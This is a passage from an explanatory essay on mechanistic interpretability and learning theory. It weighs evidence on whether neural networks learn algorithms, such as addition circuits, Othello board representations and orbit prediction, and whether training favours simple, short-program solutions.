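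A 2026 follow-up, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, provides evidence for an organised procedure. Researchers at Goodfire, an American start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models, found a group of neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that performs addition in several tasks. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The neurons can be sorted by the circle they read and write, and each has a similar pattern of activity whether the task involves numbers, days or months.

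This reuse is hard to explain if the model has separate rules of thumb for each task. The module resembles a subroutine, a piece of a program that other parts can call. The researchers also changed which month the model named by directly changing the module's output, but they had to make the circles many times larger than they naturally are. Goodfire describes the account as compelling but incomplete.

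GPT-J gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, whereas the school method of addition never fails if every step is carried out correctly. These errors do not prove that the model has no algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues expected failed problems to have too few matching heuristics, but found that they had more than the successful ones. On failed problems, the neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which examined sums of several numbers, attributes errors to noise that pushes a continuous internal value over the boundary between one digit and the next. Both findings are consistent with a sound procedure carried out imprecisely, although weak or badly calibrated heuristics could also produce them.

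For addition of small numbers, then, the two accounts probably describe one mechanism at different levels. Each neuron is narrow, but together they cover the possible remainders systematically enough to count as a procedure. The same was true of the hidden units in the modular addition networks.

That conclusion may not extend to other arithmetic. For whole-number division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a generic statistical summary of the same size. Nikankin and colleagues found that, across all four operations, about 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operation were not important for the others. Multiplication and division may depend more on separate heuristics.

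The models in these studies also treat a small number such as 85 as a single token, so they can add without handling digits one at a time. A model needs some further method to add longer numbers, or to add at all if it splits every number into digits. These studies did not identify such a method.

### Disorder and the wrong level

Most of the inside of a large model looks less orderly than its addition circuit. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training is part of the reason. They compared small networks that each draw one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and outputting its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing which ones to breed. The researchers trained the others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

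One evolved network drew a skull, and changing a single weight could open and close its mouth while leaving the rest of the face intact. The trained network drew practically the same skull, but changing one of its weights distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. The researchers call the trained network's internal organisation fractured, because it computes one regularity separately in several places, and entangled, because changing one thing disturbs others. They suspect that large models have the same problem and that it harms their ability to generalise, create and continue learning.

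These are two real networks with nearly the same function and different effective programs. If large models are mostly like the trained skull network, the middle claim is doubtful. But each of these networks had only one picture to reproduce. A network that never has to draw another face gains nothing from treating the mouth as a separate part, whereas a language model that adds numbers, days and months can save weights by using one module for all of them. A long series of human choices also shaped the evolved networks. The experiment shows that gradient descent can produce a disorderly solution where a tidy one exists, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens in large models.

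Furman responds to apparent disorder in models by comparing them with the games-console chip, which suggests that researchers are looking at the wrong level. The comparison draws on a 2017 paper by Jonas and Kording, who used a simulated processor that ran three games. They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Some transistors were needed for only one game, but a neuroscientist who called one of them the "Donkey Kong transistor" would have been mistaken, because they do simple jobs, such as helping to add binary digits, that only that game happened to need at that point.

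Finding that a model needs certain neurons or a circuit for one task is not enough to establish what they do. This limits the evidence both for and against the view that models learn algorithms. For example, deleting certain neurons does the most harm to sums with an even first number, but this does not prove that those neurons recognise even numbers. They might be part of a more general procedure that matters most for those sums.

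The analogy also assumes what Furman needs to prove. Jonas and Kording knew that the chip ran programs because engineers had designed it to, and they could compare their results with its documented design. Trained networks have no such documentation. If a tidy result is treated as evidence of a program and an untidy one is blamed on the tools, no finding can count against his claim.

Letting researchers choose any level would make the problem worse. If they could use any translation between a network's activity and the steps of a proposed program, however complicated, the translation could do the computation itself. They could then find almost any program in any network that gives the right answers. Inspecting networks therefore cannot disprove the general claim that every network contains a program at some level.

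Experiments can still disprove claims about particular tasks. A researcher can specify in advance which intermediate quantities a program uses, allow only a simple translation, and predict how replacing one of those quantities will change the answer. The helix proposal passed such a test for addition but did less well for division. The share of such proposals that succeed across many tasks would be a fair measure of the middle claim. Without these results, Furman's reply removes an objection to the program view but gives no reason to believe that view.

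### Readable neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had worked on *Zoom In*, challenged the premise that networks are messy. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* returns to a neuron in InceptionV1 that is active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years researchers had cited it as an example of polysemanticity, in which one neuron represents several unrelated things. Many explained polysemanticity by superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting unrelated concepts share neurons.

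Cammarata thinks the neuron detects a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. A 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

Cammarata attributes most other apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron seemed to respond to a random mixture of the letters "pr", encoded web addresses and Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

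A neuron's output can move in two directions, positive or negative, and each direction is called a "pole". From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large language model with publicly available weights, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a similar recount for GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of them. With modern AI tools, he now finds that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

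The main concern is the standard used, not the sample size, since a sample of 500 puts the sampling error at about four percentage points. The 2023 project scored an explanation by how well another model could use it to predict the neuron's activity, but a neuron can have one main meaning and still behave unpredictably much of the time. thezvi warns that the figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent are not directly comparable, and they also come from different models.

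Neel Nanda, whose team deciphered the modular addition network and who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to the standard too. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He considers Cammarata's definition of a single meaning too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The history of the "diy" neuron, for example, connects "iy" with "do it yourself", but a person who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably say it had two meanings. If any chain of associations counts as one concept, a high percentage is easy to reach. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the technical paper that should let others check the figures had not appeared when he published the essay.

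Even if the figures are right, readable neurons would not necessarily form a program. Nikankin and colleagues could describe 91 per cent of the important neurons in their arithmetic circuits, but concluded that the models had no algorithm. The difference between a program and a bag of heuristics lies in how the neurons combine. Nanda's other worry, reported by Hindustan Times, is that partially understanding each neuron will not guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron that recognises pointed objects could have a quite different role when it is active together with another.

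Cammarata's findings would still matter to Furman's argument, because if it makes sense to study a network one neuron at a time, the microprocessor analogy can no longer explain a failure to find programs there. The examples also give less support than one might expect to the idea that networks learn short programs. One neuron tracks the sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one, and Cammarata reports that neurons in larger models respond to narrower concepts. thezvi likens this to brute force, with a new neuron for each new concept.

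A network built this way could still compose its concepts step by step, as the car detector does, but the resulting program would be enormous. Its size alone would not refute the strong claim, because a model of human language has to store many facts, and even the shortest program that predicted them well might be very long. To tell a long program from a large collection of detectors, researchers would have to trace the connections between neurons and identify what passes along them. For addition in GPT-J, they have identified the inputs and the output, but not the step that combines the inputs.

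## Whether models recover the process behind their data

Nobody knows what program, if any, produced a language model's training text, so it is hard to say what program the model should have learned. In other experiments, researchers know the rules behind the data and can check whether a network has recovered them. But they disagree about what counts as recovery, and the same network can pass one test and fail another.

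### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play. The lists represented each square with an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the data showed that there was a board or that discs had colours.

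On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any of the games that started with it. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of the board from the network's internal activity. A probe with one hidden layer got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums, always got more than 20 per cent wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes did poorly because they were trained to predict whether each disc was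 black or white. The network instead records, in a simple linear form, whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's activity until the probe gave a different colour for one square, then compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The average would have been 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. On boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. These results are more convincing because such boards could not have appeared in the training data.

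This is strong evidence for the weak claim. The network works out the board from the moves, then the legal moves from the board, without being given either step. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) takes such results as support for the idea that language models can learn the rules of a complex system instead of memorising patterns. But being able to read the board from the network does not show how the network calculates it.

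Researchers who traced Othello-GPT's neurons in 2024 guessed that the model uses many local rules. For example, one neuron is active when a player has just moved at A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. Other neurons respond to arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Neurons in three of the later layers identified about three-quarters of the 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly.

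A model that uses local rules may still be running an algorithm. The obvious program for Othello updates the board after every move, which takes up to 60 sequential steps. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and it cannot feed a finished board back in to calculate the next one. Any program that fits these limits has to check many squares at once, so its parts will look like separate local rules. Fast electronic circuits for addition look similar, because they work on many digits at once.

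It is more useful to ask whether one short description, such as "check every line from every square", could generate all the rules. The A4 rule did not carry over to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, which suggests that the rules are less regular than that. But the researchers deciphered only part of the network and could not rule out that it also contains a more compact algorithm.

### Routes through Manhattan

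Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested networks by their behaviour alone. They argue that checking whether a network's next move is legal can be badly misleading. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping any record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

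Their own tests use continuations several moves long. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation. The distinction test checks whether, when two sequences lead to different situations, the network recognises the continuations that are possible after only one of them.

The researchers used the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and a street map with 4,580 intersections. They converted each ride into a list of compass directions and trained transformers to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. They also tested each network on detours by replacing some of its turns with other legal turns. A perfect score for compression or distinction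 is 1.

| Training data | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Routes with simulated traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the routes each network produced. Even the map from the random-walk network had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors cannot explain the network's map.

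The test is partly unfair to the first two networks. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that no shortest route takes, so it would do badly on a test of which turns are legal. This objection does not apply to the random-walk network, which still failed the compression test half the time. But that test is strict, because one mismatch among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. The same network scored 100 per cent when tested only one turn ahead, and it completed 97 per cent of its routes when half its turns were random detours. It seems to have learned most of the map, with inconsistencies that matter only over longer distances.

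Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to Othello-GPT, which scored almost perfectly, with 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for recall on distinction. A second version, which Li and colleagues had trained on championship games, scored 0.00 and 0.27. When Vafa's group replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, the first network completed 97 per cent of its games legally and the championship network only 5 per cent.

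The championship network counts against the middle claim. About 95 per cent of its top predictions were legal in games it had not seen, so it generalised fairly well, but its predictions could differ when two sequences of moves led to the same board. We can't tell from this comparison why random games worked better. They cover more unusual positions, but there were also far more of them in training, 20 million compared with about 112,000 championship games.

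### Planets and forces

Some of the same researchers later proposed a different test, based on how a trained network learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reason that a network which has learned the process behind its data should use that knowledge when it has only a few examples of a new task. For a game such as Othello, their "inductive bias probe" works as follows:

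1. The researchers propose a state that the network may have learned, such as the position on the board.
2. They assign each state a label of 0 or 1 by coin flip, and choose 100 sequences with the labels of the states they lead to.
3. They train a copy of the network on those 100 examples, then use it to label other sequences.
4. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.
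5. They measure how often sequences that lead to the same state get the same label, and how often sequences that lead to different states get different labels. They rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

In the simplest example, a counter starts at the first position in a row of five. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave it at position 2, so a network that keeps track of the position should apply what it learns about one sequence to the other. A transformer scored 0.48 on pairs of sequences that end at the same position and 0.68 on pairs that end at different positions, although its top prediction was always a legal move. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a memory after each symbol, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The architecture therefore affects whether a network uses the position, even when the rule is simple.

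On Othello, a trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict Othello moves had not made the transformer more likely to use the board in new tasks. A partial explanation is that the networks apparently kept only as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board were still the right ones. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves.

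The most striking experiment concerned planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂/r²

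where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on each orbit. Its predictions for the rest were poor. A simple method that looked up the most similar known cases did well when it had the true masses, positions and velocities.

The researchers also trained the network on forces from a larger set of solar systems, then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, including one in which the force depends only on cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The researchers concluded that the network behaves as if it uses separate heuristics for different cases rather than one law.

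The five formulas are weaker evidence than they seem, because symbolic regression may return a different strange formula for each sample when the predictions are poor, even if all the errors have the same cause. It recovered Newton's law from accurate predictions, but that shows only that it works on good data.

A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network may have had no way to learn the mass from positions. The researchers' checks mostly answer this objection. When they rescaled the forces in our solar system to remove the effect of mass, the predictions were still poor. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and gave the network two known forces from each orbit, but this did not lead to Newton's law either.

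The objection that Newton's law was not the program behind the data is harder to answer. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers calculated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse without calculating any force. A network could therefore recover that program exactly without calculating a force either. Newton's laws explain far more than orbits, but nothing in this training required a network to learn the rest. The experiment shows that a network can predict orbits accurately without learning Newton's deeper theory, but it leaves open whether the network learned Kepler's. The researchers acknowledge that their probe tests only a state they propose.

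The probe also measures how gradient descent changes a network, so a low score could mean that the network contains the state but cannot learn to use it from a few examples. This would reconcile the results on Othello, where altering a network's internal representation of the board changes its moves, but the network does not use that representation when it learns new tasks. Whether a network lacks the state or only fails to use it may not matter much to someone who wants to reuse the network, because networks that scored better on the probe were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as which player has more discs.

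### Beliefs about a hidden state

A list of Othello moves determines the board exactly. In many other processes, an observer can never be certain of the state, so the best predictor must track probabilities. Suppose a machine repeats three steps. At step A it prints 0, at step B it prints 1, and at step C it prints 0 or 1 with equal probability before returning to A.

An observer with no information gives each step a probability of 1/3. If the machine prints 1, it was not at A. It was twice as likely to be at B as at C, because B always prints 1 and C does so only half the time, so the probabilities are 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. The machine then moves to the next step, so it is now at C with probability 2/3 and at A with probability 1/3.

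Suppose the machine prints 0 next. The probability that it was at C and printed 0 is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the probability that it was at A and printed 0 is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The two are equally likely, so the machine is now at A or B with probability 1/2 each after moving.

The observer now gives 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next. Someone who knew that the machine was at C would do the same. For the symbol after that, however, the first observer gives 1 a probability of 3/4, while the second gives it zero, because A follows C and always prints 0. Predicting several symbols well therefore requires more information than the odds for the next one.

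In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers keep this information. They trained small transformers on the output of processes with hidden states, calculated the ideal beliefs about those states after each sequence, and looked for a linear relationship between the beliefs and the network's internal activity. For one process with three hidden states, the ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle, and the same fractal appeared in the network's activity. In another process, different beliefs could give the same odds for the next symbol. The network still represented these beliefs differently, but the information was spread over several layers rather than held entirely in the last one.

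The last finding may help explain why networks in the Othello probe seemed to merge boards with the same legal moves. The networks might have used distinctions between those boards in earlier layers and discarded them in the final layer, though nobody has established this. A linear fit is also weaker evidence than changing the board representation inside Othello-GPT, because a network may not use all the information that can be read from it.

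Even if the network uses these beliefs, updating them is only a small part of Solomonoff induction. The beliefs concern the current state of one process, whose rules the network learned from many training examples. Solomonoff induction also infers which process is generating the data.

### Training on random programs

Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to teach networks that larger task in *Learning Universal Predictors*, also published in 2024. They generated random programs for a simple universal computer, ran them for a limited time and trained networks to predict the output. As in the coin-flip version of Solomonoff induction, outputs that short programs can produce turn up more often. A network that perfectly minimised its log loss on unlimited data of this kind would make the same predictions as a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction.

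Larger networks predicted the outputs better, and some of what they learned transferred to other kinds of sequence. The researchers could not measure exactly how far the networks were from Solomonoff induction, since nobody can compute it. But the results suggest that networks can represent something like a universal predictor, and that gradient descent can make progress towards one when the data are suitable.

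The preference for short programs was in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that networks have that preference to begin with. A network with a quite different bias could learn to imitate it from enough examples. The strong claim is about ordinary training, where the data are photographs or text and the preference for simple programs has to come from the architecture and gradient descent.

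Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the difference by turning their example of an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 into a model of evolution. Each creature is born with a fixed function and survives each day only if its output equals that day's input. If all functions were equally common at the start, creatures that survive the first three days do no better than chance on a new input on the fourth. If simple functions were more common, more of these creatures survive the fourth day.

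Networks trained on random programs also depend on the bias they start with, because they see only a finite sample and still have to predict the output of programs unlike those in it.

### Programs that reproduce wrong answers

The rule behind an ARC puzzle is also known, but a correct answer shows little about how a solver found it. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) therefore studied wrong answers, which they collected from people and from two language models that reason in writing, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort.

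For each wrong answer, they started with a program that solves the puzzle and had another language model propose changes to a few lines. They ran each altered program and kept it only if its output differed from the wrong answer in at most two cells. They found such a program for 49 per cent of the human errors they analysed and between 51 and 63 per cent of the models' errors.

The resulting programs were shorter than the correct ones. The method causes some of this shortening, because it can replace lines and remove unused ones but cannot add any. To measure this effect, LeGris and colleagues applied the same procedure to correct answers. On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, programs for correct answers were 5.2 per cent shorter than the originals, while programs for human errors were 19.1 per cent shorter. Programs for the models' errors were also shorter than those for correct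 answers, by 11.9 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate, and by 29.3 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort.

This is a preference for simple rules, but not the kind that the strong claim requires. The models inferred each rule from a few examples in a prompt while their weights stayed fixed, so the result is not direct evidence about which weights training selects.

The rules were also often too simple to fit the evidence. Only 6.7 per cent of Qwen3.5-27B's error programs, and 3.0 per cent of those for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, reproduced every example in the puzzle. Solomonoff induction would have eliminated the rest, however short. LeGris and colleagues suggest that both people and models settle for a rule that seems good enough. This fits the finding that the shortening was greatest when models reasoned least.

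It is also uncertain whether the solvers used these particular rules. The researchers tested the method on 148 errors they had produced with known programs. The method found a program for almost every error when it could change up to three lines. It found the original program only about two-thirds of the time, because different programs often gave the same wrong answer.

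## Whether networks prefer simple solutions

The strong claim requires networks to favor simple solutions even though the loss has no explicit term for simplicity. Researchers have looked for this bias in networks with random weights and in the penalty on large weights.

### Why some bias is unavoidable

The earlier example of an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18, observed at three points, shows why a learner needs a bias, which Ebtekar and colleagues prove by counting. With 16 inputs unobserved, 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, and 19¹⁵ of them give each possible value of f(0). A learner that gives them all equal weight therefore has a 1 in 19 chance of predicting f(0) correctly. More data would not help, because even after 18 observations, 19 functions would still fit, one for each possible value at the last input. This is a simple case of the No Free Lunch theorems, which imply that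 any learner that beats chance on some functions must do worse than chance on others.

Statisticians often respond by choosing a small class of functions in advance, so that a good fit is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the size of the class can't explain why a line through all three points seems more natural. In this arithmetic there are only 361 straight lines, compared with 130,321 polynomials with powers up to x³, but the functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ also form a class of 361, and one of them is the rule that gives f(0) = 9. A low degree isn't always a good guide to simplicity either. Rounding down to the nearest ten is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it badly.

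The counting argument shows that any network that generalises has some bias. Researchers have to examine networks to find out whether that bias favours short programs.

### Networks with random weights

One way to do this is to skip training and look at what a network computes when its weights are random. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network small enough that they could write down its whole function. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them.

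Some functions appeared again and again among the ten billion random networks. If every function were equally likely, the networks would almost certainly all have computed different ones. The most common function had a probability of about 1 per cent, and the function at rank r was about r times less likely. If this pattern holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, since ten billion samples can reveal only the most common functions.

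To measure complexity, the researchers wrote each function's 128 outputs in order as a string and applied a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated patterns. All the common functions had low complexity. More probable functions also tended to have shorter minimal Boolean expressions.

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a general bound on the probability P(f) that random weights produce a function f:

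P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is a computable estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. Suppose, for example, that one in 1,024 random networks computes a certain function. Someone who knows the architecture can give common functions short codes and rare functions long ones, so this function gets a code of about 10 bits. A program for the function then needs only those 10 bits and a short description of the architecture. A function with no short description therefore cannot be common.

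The evidence for the bias comes from the experiment, not the bound, which would also hold if every function had the same tiny probability. The bound also allows simple functions to be rare, and parity is probably one of these. It has a very short program, but flipping any input changes the answer. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that probability also correlated with two measures of how sensitive the output is to such changes, and parity is as sensitive as a function can be. A bias against sensitive functions is a preference for smoothness, which overlaps only partly with a preference for short programs.

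The researchers found a similar pattern in a four-layer convolutional network applied to 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured complexity in this case by estimating how densely the boundaries between labels are packed around the images. This measure is also closer to smoothness than to program length.

### Weakening the bias

Earlier studies could not show that this bias causes good generalisation, because they had no way to change it much. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) changed it substantially by varying the spread of the starting weights, which they drew from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation from 1 to 8. They kept the seven inputs but used ten layers of 40 units that apply the tanh function, which squeezes any total into the range from −1 to 1.

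With large weights, most tanh units are close to −1 or 1, and a small change in the input can flip them. These flips multiply over ten layers, so similar inputs can produce unrelated outputs, and the preference for simple functions weakens. The scale of the weights hardly mattered for units that replace negative totals with zero. Doubling a positive total doubles the output of such a unit. Ignoring any constant terms, larger weights therefore enlarge the network's final output without changing its sign, which determines the answer. The strength of the bias depends on the type of unit and the scale of the weights, both of which engineers choose.

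Mingard and colleagues trained these networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance. On simple targets, the strongly biased networks (standard deviation 1) made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones (standard deviation 8). The strongly biased networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the weakly biased ones usually learned a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets.

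The researchers estimate that even the weakly biased network is about 10²⁵ times as likely to compute one of the simplest functions as an average one. This bias is still too weak to make simple functions likely overall, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to produce any level of complexity. The network with a standard deviation of 1 came close to this balance. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the functions with a complexity of 100 are together about a million times as likely as the simplest.

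The preference for simple solutions is therefore stronger than the mild one the commenter expected, at least in this small system. Each extra bit of Lempel–Ziv complexity roughly halves a function's probability. Solomonoff's formula has the same rate, but it measures complexity by program length.

In another test, the researchers discarded any solution whose complexity exceeded a cap. As they raised the cap above the target's complexity, the unbiased learner's error grew steadily, while the strongly biased network's error hardly changed. A strong enough bias can therefore replace the limit on capacity that classical theory would require.

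### Whether training keeps the bias

Results from random weights apply to trained networks only if gradient descent finds functions in roughly the same proportions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), by some of the same researchers, tested this on several standard networks and data sets. It studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version of the method, which estimates the slopes from a few examples at a time. For each function that fitted the training examples, the researchers compared how likely training was to find it with how likely random weights that fitted the examples were to produce it. The two probabilities correlated closely, and the researchers concluded that gradient descent is not the main source of the bias.

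Mingard and colleagues went further and predicted the outcome of training from the random networks. In their approximation,

probability of finding a function of complexity K ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε)^m

where P(K) is the probability that random weights give a function of that complexity, m is the number of training examples, and ε is the error rate of the most accurate functions of that complexity. For example, a function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs has about a 12 per cent chance of fitting 20 random examples. The prediction uses no information about gradient descent, but it matched the main trends for both weight scales.

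The calculation leaves out training and still predicts the difference, so the weaker bias probably accounts for most of it. This helps to rule out the possibility that large starting weights harmed Mingard's networks through their effect on training, which was plausible because such weights delayed generalisation in the grokking experiments.

On the assumption that training samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the data, Valle Pérez and colleagues also derive a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average test error over training runs satisfies

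−ln(1 − test error) ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

where P is the probability that random weights fit all m training examples. Take 1,000 examples with yes-or-no labels, and let δ be 0.05. If P is 2^(−200), the test error is at most about 14 per cent. For random labels, P is typically about 2^(−1000), and the limit rises to 51 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The formula contains no measure of complexity, so the guarantee depends only on how well the network's bias suits the data.

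The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Larger starting weights and more layers made generalisation worse, as the theory predicts, but the systems were too big for them to repeat the full calculation.

The bias also appears in models that do not learn features. Mingard and colleagues report it in Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks, and in kernels derived from networks. The bias can help explain why a network generalises at all, but it is poor evidence for the middle claim because lazy networks have it too. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that the training method introduces.

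A result by Gon Buzaglo and others comes closer to supporting the strong claim. As Ebtekar and colleagues summarise it, functions that much narrower networks can also compute take up disproportionately large regions of a wide network's weight space. Random weights that fit the data are therefore more likely to compute one of these functions. Small networks can encode small circuits, so this is a step towards showing a preference for short programs, but nobody has shown that the result extends to all short programs.

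### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay offers another possible route to simplicity. The grokking experiments could not show whether training favoured short programs or only small weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that in one class of networks the two nearly coincide, provided that training finds the best possible solution. For a function f with high Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the theorem is

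smallest possible Σ |wⱼ|ᵖ / δᵖ ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The minimum is over all networks in the class that compute f exactly, and δ is now the spacing between permitted weight values. The formula includes a logarithm that the paper's title omits, and the ratio of its two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. When p = 2, weight decay penalises the sum in this formula.

The networks are looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly until a special unit signals them to stop. Each pass adds a position to their working memory, so they can run any program, unlike an ordinary transformer that makes a single pass through a fixed number of layers. The theorem also requires every weight to be a multiple of δ, up to a fixed maximum size. Without a limit of this kind, a single weight could hold unlimited information in its digits.

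One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Every non-zero weight has size at least δ and therefore adds at least 1 to the left-hand side, so a small sum means few non-zero weights. A program can reproduce the network by listing its N non-zero weights, and most of the list records where each weight belongs. Removing units with no incoming weights leaves at most about N units, so each location takes about log₂ N bits. The program is therefore about N log₂ N bits long, and N cannot be much smaller than K/log₂ K.

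The other half turns the shortest program for f into a network. Musat stores the program in a large square table of weights, each either 0 or δ, by choosing which entries are zero. A table with b rows and k non-zero entries can store about k log₂(b²/k) bits, so in a big enough table each non-zero weight stores roughly log₂ K bits. A small circuit then reads the program from the table, and another circuit of fixed size runs it.

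The approximation becomes accurate very slowly as programs get longer. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,000, but Musat's formula for the table gives about 376,000 non-zero weights. Even for a trillion bits, the table has about twice as many non-zero weights as the theorem's limiting formula gives.

Musat also shows that, with the right strength of weight decay, the network with the lowest total loss compresses the training data almost as well as the best program could, again in the limit of very complex tasks. But no training method is guaranteed to find this network, because such a method would let researchers closely estimate Kolmogorov complexity, which is impossible in general. Musat acknowledges that the main results concern only the best networks and don't cover how training proceeds.

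The theorem also does not account for running time. The strong claim is about efficient programs, but a looped network with small weights may need an enormous number of passes, which weight decay does not penalise. A related theorem by Arthur Jacot may be more useful because it involves circuit size, which limits the amount of computation. Under certain assumptions, it connects a measure of weight size in ResNets, a standard design without unlimited loops, with the size of the smallest circuit for the same function. But Ebtekar and colleagues note that it is not yet clear whether practical training minimises this measure of weight size.

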